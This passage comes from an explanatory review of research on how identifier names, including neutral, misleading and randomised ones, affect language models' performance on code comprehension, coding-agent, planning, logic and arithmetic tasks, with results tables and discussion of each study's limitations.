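Names can still matter in individual cases. In a binary search, which finds a value by repeatedly halving a sorted list, the researchers changed `low`, `high` and `mid` to `a`, `b` and `c`. GPT-4.1 then wrote the wrong loop condition, but it got the algorithm right once they restored the original names. Asking a model to restore the names before translating did not reliably help. On the renamed Java functions, it lowered average success from 58.2% to 54.0%. Wen and colleagues found that models sometimes introduced new errors while restoring obfuscated code.

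When a model completes code, the names in the prompt also affect which names it should write next. In *Variable Naming Impact on AI Code Completion* (2025), Yakubov tested eight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 500 Python examples in seven naming schemes. Completions averaged a semantic similarity score of 0.874 with descriptive names and 0.802 with obfuscated ones. Scores varied more with model size, from 0.743 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.898 for one with 7 billion. The same model, Magistral Small, wrote the examples, renamed their identifiers and judged the completions, so any bias it has toward certain names may have affected the result.

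### Finding the way around a repository

To fix a bug in a large project, a coding agent first has to find the relevant code, often by searching for names. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how renaming affects this work on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from public Python projects. They replaced words in each project's own identifiers and file paths with other ordinary words. For example, `QuerySet` could become `LedgerSuite`, and `Query` would then become `Ledger` in other names too. A program translated the agent's commands back into the original names, so the underlying code and tests stayed the same. Each result is an average over three sets of new names.

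| Model | Issues solved, original names | Issues solved, new names | Increase in actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 112% |

Rewording the issue, reordering the functions and rewriting the relevant code each lowered performance by at most 3.4 points. When these changes were combined with the new names, the agent used more than 80% of its additional actions to explore the project rather than edit or test it. In one issue from Django, a framework for building websites, the agent normally found the right files at once by searching for a familiar pattern in function names. With all the changes, it needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

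A model can also make up for most of the missing information by doing more work. When DeepSeek V4 Flash answered questions about repositories with the new names, it scored only 0.5 points lower but took 41% more actions. GPT-5.4 mini took 18% more actions and scored 4 points lower. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi, 2026) found a similar pattern in 660 trials with Claude Code. Cleaner code didn't change how often the agent succeeded, but the agent used 7 to 8% fewer tokens. The versions of the code differed in complexity and violations of coding rules, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of names.

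Memorisation is a serious concern with SWE-bench Verified, because the projects and their fixes are public. Chen, Yang and colleagues gave models only part of an issue and no access to the code, and found signs of recall for more than 65% of the issues. They then tested GPT-5.4 mini on 110 issues that appeared after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the full set of changes. On SWE-bench Verified, the same changes had lowered its score from 46.8% to 35.6%. The researchers conclude that the changes remove familiar cues without making the tasks harder to solve.

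The comparison is suggestive, but 110 issues are too few to be conclusive. If the changes had reduced the score by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved only four or five fewer issues, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Familiarity with a project can also help an agent that hasn't memorised the fix. For example, an agent that knows where Django defines its data fields can use that knowledge on a bug it has never seen. The new names also weren't neutral, since `Ledger` suggests accounting and may have led the agent to look in the wrong place.

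The names an agent writes can give more direct evidence of what it has recalled. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) describes an experiment that renames 5, 10 or 19 of a library's symbols and records whether the agent uses the new name, the old one, both or an invented one. An agent that writes the old name when the prompt supplies only the new one must have learned the old name in training.

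## Misleading names in code

A misleading name is a stronger test than a neutral one such as `var1`, because it should lead a model that relies on names to make one particular mistake. If the model makes that mistake more often with the misleading name than with neutral names, the name has affected its output.

The following JavaScript function comes from a 50-line animation script in a collection made up mostly of real users' prompts.

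```javascript
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

The function draws a whole number from 0 to `max` − 1 and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11, although the parameter names suggest that the result lies between `min` and `max`. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B explain the script 30 times. It got the range wrong in 26 of the answers, for example by giving it as 2 to 9. The researchers then repeated the test with other parameter names.

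| Parameter names | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| `max`, `min` | 87% |
| `upper`, `lower` | 57% |
| `range`, `offset` | 20% |
| `multiplier`, `offset` | 10% |
| `a`, `b` | 3% |

The error became less common as the names suggested upper and lower limits less strongly. It also depended on the two names appearing together. Changing only `max` to `a` reduced the error rate to 17%, and changing only `min` to `offset` reduced it to 7%. Gemma usually did the arithmetic correctly and then stated a range that contradicted it. A comment explaining what each parameter did left the error rate at 73%, while a request to look for bugs reduced it to 43%.

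Nobody planted these names for the experiment. But Karvonen and colleagues found the case through an automated search for unexpected behaviour, which favours striking examples. The case therefore shows how strong the effect can be but doesn't establish how often it occurs.

### Names borrowed from another program

In their Face/Off experiments, Shen and colleagues took about 600 pieces of code and replaced the names in each with names from another program picked at random. The paper appeared in September 2026, but its four main models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and GPT-4o mini) all date from 2024.

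In the most direct test, a model received the code and two descriptions, one of that code and one of the donor program. It had to choose the description that fitted the code.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |

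Placeholders made almost no difference to three of the models, so they could recognise the code without descriptive names. With misleading names, they chose the donor's description 21% to 27% of the time, up from about 1%, but still followed the code in roughly three cases out of four. Chance can't explain such a large change across this many pieces of code. GPT-3.5 Turbo did little better than random guessing.

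The only wrong answer in this test is the donor's description, so a model that was merely confused would also choose it more often. The models' written summaries help to rule out this explanation. Shen and colleagues compared each summary of the misleadingly named code with descriptions of that code, the donor and an unrelated program. The summaries resembled the true description most, the donor's description next and the unrelated one least. The misleading names therefore made the summaries somewhat more like a description of the donor program.

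In another version, a model saw a single description and had to say whether it matched the code. Llama 3 rejected every wrong description when the code had its original names or placeholders, but accepted 18% of them when the names were misleading. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly erred by rejecting correct descriptions. It accepted 57% of them with the original names and only 15% with misleading ones. Its accuracy changed depending on whether it was given zero, one or two worked examples, but in each case it was highest with the original names and lowest with misleading ones.

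### Finishing a program

Misleading names can also change the code a model writes. Shen and colleagues gave the models a function's first line and the beginning of its body, without the task description, and had them write the rest. The problems came from HumanEval, and a completion counted as correct if it passed the tests.

| Model | Original | Synonyms | Placeholders | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
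| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.93% | 61.42% | 65.35% | 55.51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.20% | 52.28% | 58.26% | 40.94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.22% | 83.07% | 89.37% | 57.48% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.19% | 76.38% | 83.85% | 73.22% |

The beginning of a function can have several sensible continuations, so a model that follows the names isn't always reasoning badly. Placeholders are therefore a better baseline than the original names. With placeholders, the models still completed 58% to 89% of the functions, so the code they saw was usually enough. Misleading names lowered success by a further 10 to 32 points.

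Synonyms did more harm than placeholders in all four models, even though synonyms keep more of the original meaning. Shen and colleagues suggest that unwanted associations may be the cause.

Misleading names changed how GPT-3.5 Turbo completed the mean absolute deviation function from the earlier example. With placeholder names, the model completed it correctly. When the function was called `even_odd_count`, the model wrote code that counted even and odd numbers and returned the difference. In the shuffled version, it just returned the variable that held the mean, which was called `mean_absolute_deviation`.

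In a separate test, Shen and colleagues found that changing a function's name affected summaries more than changing a parameter or local variable. They changed one identifier at a time and scored the resulting summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference. The average score was 16.78 after changing the function's name, 18.49 after changing a parameter and 19.03 after changing a local variable. The function's name occurred only 1.1 times on average, compared with 3.3 times for a parameter and 2.5 for a variable, but it usually describes the whole task, while a variable's name describes one step.

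In the matching test, moving library function names away from where the code used them lowered each model's score by another 2 to 4 points, compared with its score on code that had placeholders and a useless extra block.

Names in code can similarly steer newer models that work as coding agents. *NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents running on Qwen 3.5 27B. Suggestive names in existing code led the agents to write the suggested kind of code in 31.1% of cases on average, compared with 11.8% for random names and 6.6% for neutral ones.

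### Warnings and retraining

Shen and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt to reduce the effect of misleading names on the summarisation task. One kind included examples of renamed code with correct summaries. In the other, they warned the model that the names might be wrong and told it to replace them with placeholders before answering. Several of these prompts improved the summaries of misleadingly named code, but none made them as good as the summaries of code with its original names.

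One possible reason is that the misleading names stay in the prompt, where the model can still attend to them after writing a cleaned-up version. Renaming the identifiers with an ordinary program before the model sees the code would avoid this problem but would also remove any useful names.

Retraining on code with placeholder names helped more, but lowered scores on ordinary code. CodeT5, a small code model trained on ordinary code, scored 22.64 on summaries of code with its original names and 11.69 with misleading ones. After retraining with placeholders, it scored 20.85 and 14.95. Training on an equal mixture of ordinary and placeholder code preserved the score on ordinary code (22.68) but barely improved the score on misleading code (12.34). Two other small models showed a similar trade-off.

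These scores are a poor measure of how closely a model follows code. When the researchers shuffled all the code's tokens, GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary score fell only from 18.75 to 15.04, about the same as its score for intact code with placeholders (14.97). A summary can apparently get most of its score by mentioning the right topic.

Older work also suggests that training matters. In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested GraphCodeBERT, a small model that can match code to descriptions. They trained a separate copy for each set of replacement names and tested it on code renamed in the same way. In the search task, the model ranked the right piece of code among 999 others. Its score was the average of 1 divided by that rank, so first place counted as 100% and fourth place as 25%.

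On Java code, the score was 70.36% with the original names, 17.42% with all names replaced by random strings, and 17.03% with all names replaced by misleading ones. On Python code, it was 24.09% with random strings and 23.73% with misleading names. Misleading names therefore lowered the score only slightly more than random strings did.

The result was very different in the Face/Off version of this task, where GraphCodeBERT learned from ordinary code and only the test code had new names. It scored 93.98% with the original names, 79.81% with placeholders and 45.82% with misleading names. The results probably differ because a model trained on ordinary code learns to rely on names, while one trained on unreliable names learns to give them little weight. The studies used different test sets, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap between meaningless and misleading names is far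 larger in Face/Off.

Wang and colleagues concluded that misleading names hurt performance more than random ones. Their figures support this only weakly, because most of the differences are under one point and each result comes from a single trained model. Their evidence on function names is stronger. In the Java search task, replacing only the names in function definitions lowered performance by 9 to 12 points, while replacing only the variable names lowered it by about 3.

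The other task was to recognise when two pieces of Java code do the same thing. The score fell from 94.87% to 86.77% with random names and to 84.76% with misleading ones. Names matter less when the model can compare the code itself.

### When nearby code gives the answer

A model has good reason to use names when it describes code, searches it or completes a function. Shen and colleagues therefore added a test in which names should be unnecessary. The model had to choose the type of a variable, such as a list or a whole number, from 15 labels. The researchers selected 317 variables from 217 projects, all with types that were clear from the surrounding code, and removed comments and annotations that stated the type. For example, a variable that starts as an empty list and then has items added to it is a list even if its name is `is_ready`.

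They changed only the name of that variable, either to a placeholder or to a real name associated with a conflicting type.

| Name of the variable | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
| Placeholder | 88.3% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| Misleading | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

Renaming changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points relative to the original names, and none of these changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The only significant difference was that GPT-4o mini was, contrary to expectation, 5.4 points more accurate with misleading names than with placeholders (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 9.8 points).

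This result is as important as the large drops in the other tasks. Two of the models were also tested in the main experiments. One of them, GPT-4o mini, chose the donor's description almost a quarter of the time there but was not misled here. Evidently, a wrong name doesn't automatically override clear evidence in the code.

The comparison is flawed, however, because the researchers replaced only one name here, whereas in the main experiments they replaced every name the code defined. Changing a single local variable had little effect on summaries either, so part of the contrast may come from the number of names changed. Many of the variables also had simple types that the models nearly always got right, so a misleading name had little chance to cause errors.

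Predicting a program's output is a harder test because the model has to trace several steps, though the code still determines the answer. Le and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three other large models, and misleading names gave higher accuracy than placeholders in four of eight comparisons and lower accuracy in the other four. The models had to reason step by step, which may have reduced the influence of the names.

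Misleading names made small models less accurate in the study by Le, Nguyen and Nguyen. When these names replaced neutral ones, the two most accurate models lost accuracy mostly in JavaScript. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B fell from 58% to 38% in JavaScript but only from 70% to 65% in Python, and SmolLM3 3B fell from 45% to 26% in JavaScript and from 43% to 42% in Python. The study used only ten functions in each language, so a few unusually misleading names could have produced this pattern.

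The `randomNum` case doesn't fit a simple rule either, because Gemma usually followed the names even though a single line of arithmetic fully determines the range. Misleading names seem to do the least harm when a model can read the answer directly from a nearby line or works it out carefully. Here, Gemma had to combine two operations to describe the range in general terms, but it could take a ready-made description from the names.

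### Wrong names beside correct comments

A model can also reproduce a misleading name without misunderstanding the code. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 obfuscated JavaScript and asked for a readable version. The main program arranged the points of a network on a screen by simulating a force that pushes them away from each other. Its misleading names included `attraction` for this force and `amplification` for the operation that slows the points down.

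The first experiment used four prompts, with three runs each. The first prompt asked only for readable code, the second asked Claude to verify the names, the third asked it to check that each name matched the mathematics, and the fourth warned that someone might have planted false names. Both wrong names appeared in the reconstructed code in all 12 runs. But Claude spent longer on the prompts that asked for checking, 52.6 seconds compared with 36.6, so it probably didn't ignore the request.

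In 15 of 17 runs across several conditions, Claude used a wrong name but described the operation correctly in a comment, for instance by writing "Repulsion force strength" next to `attraction`.

Changing the task removed the wrong names much more often than asking for checks did. When the prompt asked for a fresh implementation, `attraction` remained in one of five runs and `amplification` in none. In a second program, which finds a short route between two points, the wrong names remained in all five ordinary runs and in none of the five fresh implementations. The fresh versions kept the formulas and settings that Guzmán Lorenzo checked, so Claude hadn't avoided the wrong names by writing a different algorithm. A prompt that asked for a rewrite with correct names fell in between. The right names appeared in all five runs, but `attraction` also remained in four.

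Keeping the recovered names may be reasonable. Someone who asks for a readable version of obfuscated code may want the original program back, and the names in the file are the best available evidence of what its author wrote. On this reading, Claude preserved the names in its source and used comments to explain what the code did. The results with absurd names support this reading. Claude kept `combustion` for the repelling force in all five runs, but nothing suggests that it took the program for a model of burning. If the name had misled Claude about the code, Claude would have been less likely to describe the force correctly.

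Faithfulness to the source is a weaker reason for keeping a misleading name when the prompt asks for each name to match the mathematics. Claude also didn't preserve names consistently. When all the replacements came from engineering, it discarded them and used the right names in all five runs, perhaps because the whole set clearly belonged to another field. Regardless of why Claude kept the name, a later reader or model would find `attraction` in the code and might not read the comment.

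On readable code, Claude corrected the wrong names. This is much weaker evidence than the main experiments, because these were single exploratory runs and Claude could use tools, which it couldn't do in the main experiments. In a small follow-up, a new instance of Claude received the reconstructed code, now readable but with its wrong names, and had to verify each name. It noticed the problem in two of three runs but never fully corrected the code.

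The study covers two programs and essentially one model, with three to six runs for most conditions. One person designed the tests, ran them and scored the comments while knowing which names were wrong. But a script counted the surviving names, and another model's results matched the script's on 17 of 20 answers. In the other three, the script had missed a wrong name.

### Swapped Python functions

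In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment that put misleading names in even sharper conflict with the rules. They used the fact that Python lets a program reassign the names of its built-in functions.

```python
len, print = print, len
def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

Normally, `len` returns the length of an object and `print` displays an object. The first line swaps the two names, so to display the length of `x`, the function must now continue with `len(print(x))`, even though `print(len(x))` looks far more natural. Unlike consistent renaming, the swap gives two familiar names each other's meaning, as flipped category labels do.

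The researchers made 1,000 such problems from functions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For each problem, they compared the probability that a model gave to the right continuation with the probability it gave to the usual but wrong one. The loss on a problem was

−log [P(right) / (P(right) + P(wrong))].

The loss is 0.69 if a model assigns both continuations equal probability, and 4.62 if it assigns the wrong one 100 times the probability of the right one.

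Every model preferred the wrong continuation. In Meta's OPT family and OpenAI's GPT-3 family, this preference grew stronger as the models got larger. It was mostly flat across sizes in the CodeGen models, which had more training on code, and the trend was unclear in Google's FLAN-T5. OpenAI's Codex seemed to improve with size, but only two sizes were available. A plausible explanation for the GPT-3 and OPT results is that larger models are better at predicting ordinary code, in which `print` nearly always has its usual meaning.

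A model might understand the swap and still show this preference, because its probabilities partly reflect how common a piece of text is, and code that swaps these functions is very rare. Miceli-Barone and colleagues therefore showed chat models both versions of each program and asked which was correct. Two early Claude models chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 less than 4% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the models were following the usual meanings. In a few longer conversations, hints didn't lead ChatGPT or GPT-4 to the right continuation either.

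Larger models' growing confidence may be specific to these model families and this task. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen looked at 50 problems that small open models got wrong with both neutral and misleading names. The models' confidence in their wrong answers was lower with misleading names than with neutral ones on 26 problems and higher on 24.

No one appears to have published a rerun of the swapped-function experiment on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. These models can reason at length before answering, which would give them a chance to note the swap and apply it step by step, but the 2023 results can't show whether they would succeed.

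## Renamed symbols in planning, logic and arithmetic problems

Planning puzzles allow a cleaner renaming test than most code, because the rules determine which plans are correct and a program can check every step. The best-known puzzle is Blocksworld, in which a robot arm moves blocks one at a time to build stacks. Researchers usually write it in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), where they state what must be true before each action and what the action changes. Here is the pick-up action, first with the usual names and then with random strings.

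```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (arm-empty) (on-table ?x) (clear ?x))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (arm-empty))
               (not (clear ?x)) (not (on-table ?x))))
```

```
(:action tltezi
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (jqlyol) (oxtslo ?x) (adohre ?x))
  :effect (and (ivbmyg ?x) (not (jqlyol))
               (not (adohre ?x)) (not (oxtslo ?x))))
```

The first version follows the standard encoding in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026). The second uses strings from *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026). Both versions require an empty arm and a block on the table with nothing on top of it. If the renaming is consistent throughout the puzzle, both versions have the same solutions. A classical planner, which searches through possible sequences of actions,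 works equally well on either, just as a compiler does with renamed code.

### Mystery Blocksworld

The standard renamed version is Mystery Blocksworld. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) took the idea from a disguised domain by Drew McDermott and replaced the names with either random strings or misleading words. With the misleading words, picking up a block becomes `attack`, and a block on the table becomes a `planet`. In the puzzle below, block C starts on top of A, B stands alone, and the goal is a stack with C at the bottom, A in the middle and B on top.

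| Step | Ordinary names | Mystery names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | feast C from A |
| 2 | put down C | succumb C |
| 3 | pick up A | attack A |
| 4 | stack A on C | overcome A from C |
| 5 | pick up B | attack B |
| 6 | stack B on A | overcome B from A |

Early models solved almost none of the puzzles with renamed symbols. GPT-3 solved none of 600 puzzles with misleading words and one with random strings. In a second paper with the same main title, Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, which solved 210 of 600 ordinary puzzles but only one with misleading words and none with random strings. When they wrote the puzzles in a PDDL style, GPT-4 solved 106 with ordinary names and three with misleading ones. *PlanBench* (2022), a planning benchmark whose later versions cover GPT-4, reports slightly better results, with 26 of 600 solved with misleading words and 12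 with random strings. It concludes that GPT-4's ordinary successes were "more likely due to pattern matching rather than reasoning".

In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky (2024) gave renamed puzzles to a model trained to plan with the original names. The model tended to ignore the new rules and write actions from ordinary Blocksworld. This error came from the names it had learned in training rather than from the meanings of new names such as `attack`.

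These results were good evidence that the models of the time relied on familiar words. Many people took them as proof of a much broader claim, that language models can't plan at all. That claim began to look doubtful when *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. o1 solved 247 of 600 puzzles with misleading words and 224 with random strings, while a classical planner solved all of them. *EvoPlan* (2026) still lists 0% for language models that plan directly on renamed puzzles, but it copied those figures from an earlier paper.

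### Newer models on harder tasks

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp ran the most thorough test so far in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (November 2025, later revised to include newer models). They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. Their largest Blocksworld puzzle had 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps, whereas PlanBench's Blocksworld puzzles have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps.

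Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and a separate program checked its plan. In the renamed version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, objects and predicates (properties and relations such as `on-table`).

| Model | Solved, original names | Solved, random strings | Net loss |
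|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |

GPT-3.5 solved no tasks with either set of names. The best classical planner solved 234 of the 360 tasks, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat that planner with the original names and came within three tasks of it when random strings replaced them.

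Each model tried each task only once, so some of these changes must be random variation between runs. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more tasks in one domain after renaming. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a net loss of 14 tasks. If more than about 50 of its 360 results changed, a simple paired test would not distinguish that loss from chance, and the published totals don't show how many changed. GPT-5's net loss of 53 and DeepSeek-R1's net loss of 64 are too large to attribute to chance, however many results changed.

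The losses also depended on the domain. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 19 solved tasks to 3 in Blocksworld and from 10 to 0 in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. In Spanner, where plans repeat the same few actions, it fell only from 38 to 34.

Gemini 3.1 Pro compensated for the missing names by using substantially more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks. It sometimes reached the limit of 65,536 tokens, which may have caused some of its failures. Any extra tokens needed to write the random strings would also add up over a plan of several hundred steps.

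A model may also recognize a familiar problem after its symbols are renamed. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified four of the eight domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) from their structure alone. It could then use what it had learned about them, such as the standard Blocksworld method of first moving every block to the table. It never identified the other four (Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers and Spanner).

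Without names, Gemini solved seven fewer tasks in each group of domains, going from 104 to 97 in the four it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained its strong results, it should have lost far more in the domains it didn't recognise. Its written reasoning may not mention everything it recognises, but memory of famous puzzles probably doesn't account for most of what it could do without names.

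### Replacing names a few at a time

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B at temperature zero on the same 40 Blocksworld puzzles, with a growing share of the names replaced by meaningless tokens.

| Names replaced | Valid plans out of 40 | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 67.5% | 52.0–79.9% |
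| 25% | 25 | 62.5% | 47.0–75.8% |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5% | 32.9–62.5% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% | 24.2–53.0% |
| All | 16 | 40.0% | 26.3–55.4% |

With only 40 puzzles, the differences between neighbouring rows mean little, and the rise at the end is a single puzzle. The overall loss of 11 puzzles is more reliable. It would be significant in a paired test unless the result changed on more than about 31 of the 40 puzzles.

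Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to the loss of meaning. The model never refused a task, but it wrote more malformed actions and more actions that the rules didn't allow at that point. Some of these may be copying errors, since a misspelled random string counts as a failure even if the action is otherwise correct.

The choice of puzzles also made a large difference, which shows how much scores from such small samples can vary. On another set of 40 puzzles with ordinary names, the same model solved only 30%. It solved 35% of a separate set of Mystery puzzles, but comparing these two figures doesn't measure the effect of renaming, because the sets contain different puzzles.

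Qwen failed 41% of the puzzles it had solved with the original names, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. One likely reason is that Qwen had less room to reason, since Debnath and colleagues limited its output to 2,048 tokens and told it to return only the final plan. Additional reasoning can help even when the names stay the same. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on ordinary Blocksworld from 49.8% to 89.3% by having it criticise and revise its own plans.

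Kharlapenko and colleagues made a closer comparison with 300 four-block puzzles. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 38% with ordinary names and none with the Mystery names. QwQ-32B, a model of the same size and family trained to reason at length, solved 96% with ordinary names and 35% with Mystery names. It wrote about 16,000 tokens per Mystery puzzle and 3,600 per ordinary one. GPT-4.1's score fell from 92% to 18%. The ordinary prompt describes the rules in everyday sentences, while the Mystery prompt lists the facts each action requires, so the names may not explain all of each drop.

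Long reasoning can't fully explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro depends less on names, because DeepSeek-R1 also reasons at length and lost the same share of its solved tasks as Qwen. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also a newer and generally stronger model, and the comparison can't show which part of its training made the difference.

### Twenty sets of names for one puzzle

Most planning studies try only one or two sets of replacement names. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried 20 on QwQ-32B and found that results differed greatly between them. The table shows nine of these sets. Each set also replaced the five predicates.

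| Pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| `tltezi`, `jchntg`, `deesdu`, `xavirm` | 65% |
| `whisper`, `banish`, `entangle`, `unmask` | 48% |
| `attack`, `succumb`, `overcome`, `feast` | 33% |
| `flixate`, `grample`, `chonder`, `sprill` | 29% |
| `chop`, `serve`, `season`, `taste` | 27% |
| `prosecute`, `acquit`, `testify`, `appeal` | 14% |
| `release`, `grasp`, `separate`, `combine` | 7% |
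| `plant`, `harvest`, `nurture`, `prune` | 5% |
| `open`, `close`, `connect`, `disconnect` | 5% |

With 300 puzzles per set, sampling error is at most about three points, so the range from 5% to 48% among the sets made of words is too wide to be due to chance. Researchers who had tried only the gardening names would have concluded that QwQ could hardly plan without the usual vocabulary.

Random strings worked best because QwQ recognised the puzzle and translated it back into Blocksworld, using about 2,000 tokens instead of 15,000 to 20,000. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that QwQ's training data included a similar version of the puzzle. Random strings are therefore not always a neutral baseline, especially for a famous puzzle.

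Kharlapenko and colleagues argue that names do the most harm when they form a coherent story of their own, as the legal and gardening terms do. The cooking terms don't fit this explanation well, since their score of 27% is slightly above the median of 25% for the 19 sets of words. In the set that starts with `release`, the names mean nearly the opposite of the actions, which may be why its score was so low. But invented words such as `flixate`, which have no meaning to interfere, scored only slightly above the median. The experiment shows that the choice of names matters a great deal, but with just one or two examples of each type of disguise, it doesn't settle which property of the names is responsible.

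The researchers also found that as QwQ reasoned, its hidden states for different names of the same action became more alike, levelling off after about 7,000 tokens. When they inserted averaged versions of these states early in new attempts, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 1.8 points in the settings with a significant effect. They tested several layers, so this is weak evidence that this growing similarity helps QwQ solve the puzzles. The results fit the idea that a model needs a long stretch of text to attach a new role to an old word.

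### Believable and unbelievable conclusions

In logic problems, changing the words can also change whether a conclusion is believable. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are true, whatever the terms stand for. The following three syllogisms have the same invalid form.

| Conclusion | Argument |
|---|---|
| Believable | All dogs are animals. Some animals are pets. So some dogs are pets. |
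| Unbelievable | All dogs are animals. Some animals are cats. So some dogs are cats. |
| Nonsense | All florps are brins. Some brins are tuvs. So some florps are tuvs. |

A model that judges only the form rejects all three versions, while a model that judges by plausibility accepts the first and rejects the second. Plausibility gives no guidance on the nonsense version.

Dasgupta and colleagues found in 2022 that language models share this human bias. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their results as showing that models tended to call an argument valid when it was believable and invalid when it went against common sense, regardless of its logical form.

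A 2026 shared task, in which several teams built systems for the same problem, tested this with 960 syllogisms. The organisers balanced the set by validity and believability, according to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), one of the entries. They scored systems on accuracy and on a "content effect", which *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) defines as the average of two differences in accuracy, one between valid and invalid arguments and one between plausible and implausible arguments.

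This measure can be above zero even when believability has no influence on the answers. Suppose a model gets 90% of the valid arguments right and 70% of the invalid ones, whether or not they are believable. It answers "valid" too often, so its content effect is (20 + 0)/2, or 10 points.

Asking a model to reason doesn't necessarily remove the bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt told models to think step by step and ignore plausibility. Their reasoning often just justified the believable answer. But the models had at most 512 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about models that can reason for tens of thousands.

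Removing the content works better. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) converted each argument to its logical structure before judging it, which greatly reduced the content effect. But a fixed program made the final judgement, so the result doesn't show that a language model reasons better about made-up words than about familiar ones.

### Names and numbers in mathematics

GSM-Symbolic, by Mirzadeh and colleagues, is the best-known test of this kind in arithmetic. They took 100 school-level word problems and wrote 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Accuracy fell across the 25 models they tested, and they concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

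*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test on 20 of these models, all open and with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Only eight showed a statistically significant change, even before correction for multiple tests. The new problems also tended to contain larger numbers, and after adjusting for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight. In one small model, Gemma 2B, the drop disappeared when the worked examples first listed what each quantity referred to, so the model may have had trouble matching values to objects. Because names and numbers changed together, the comparison can't isolate the effect of changing only a person's name.

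Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, changed only the variable names in four versions of 1,051 problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for university students. In one problem, the radius *r* became `radius`, `monument`, `perimeterlength` or `qzxwvtnp`. They also wrote a fifth version that kept the solution method but changed the problem and its answer. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of the 18 models.

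| Model | Original | Descriptive | Unrelated | Misleading | Garbled | Changed problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 75.2 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 72.9 | 63.5 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1 | 59.0 | 56.6 | 55.9 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
| o3 | 51.5 | 52.8 | 47.6 | 49.5 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5 | 23.0 | 22.2 | 21.7 | 21.4 | 13.8 |

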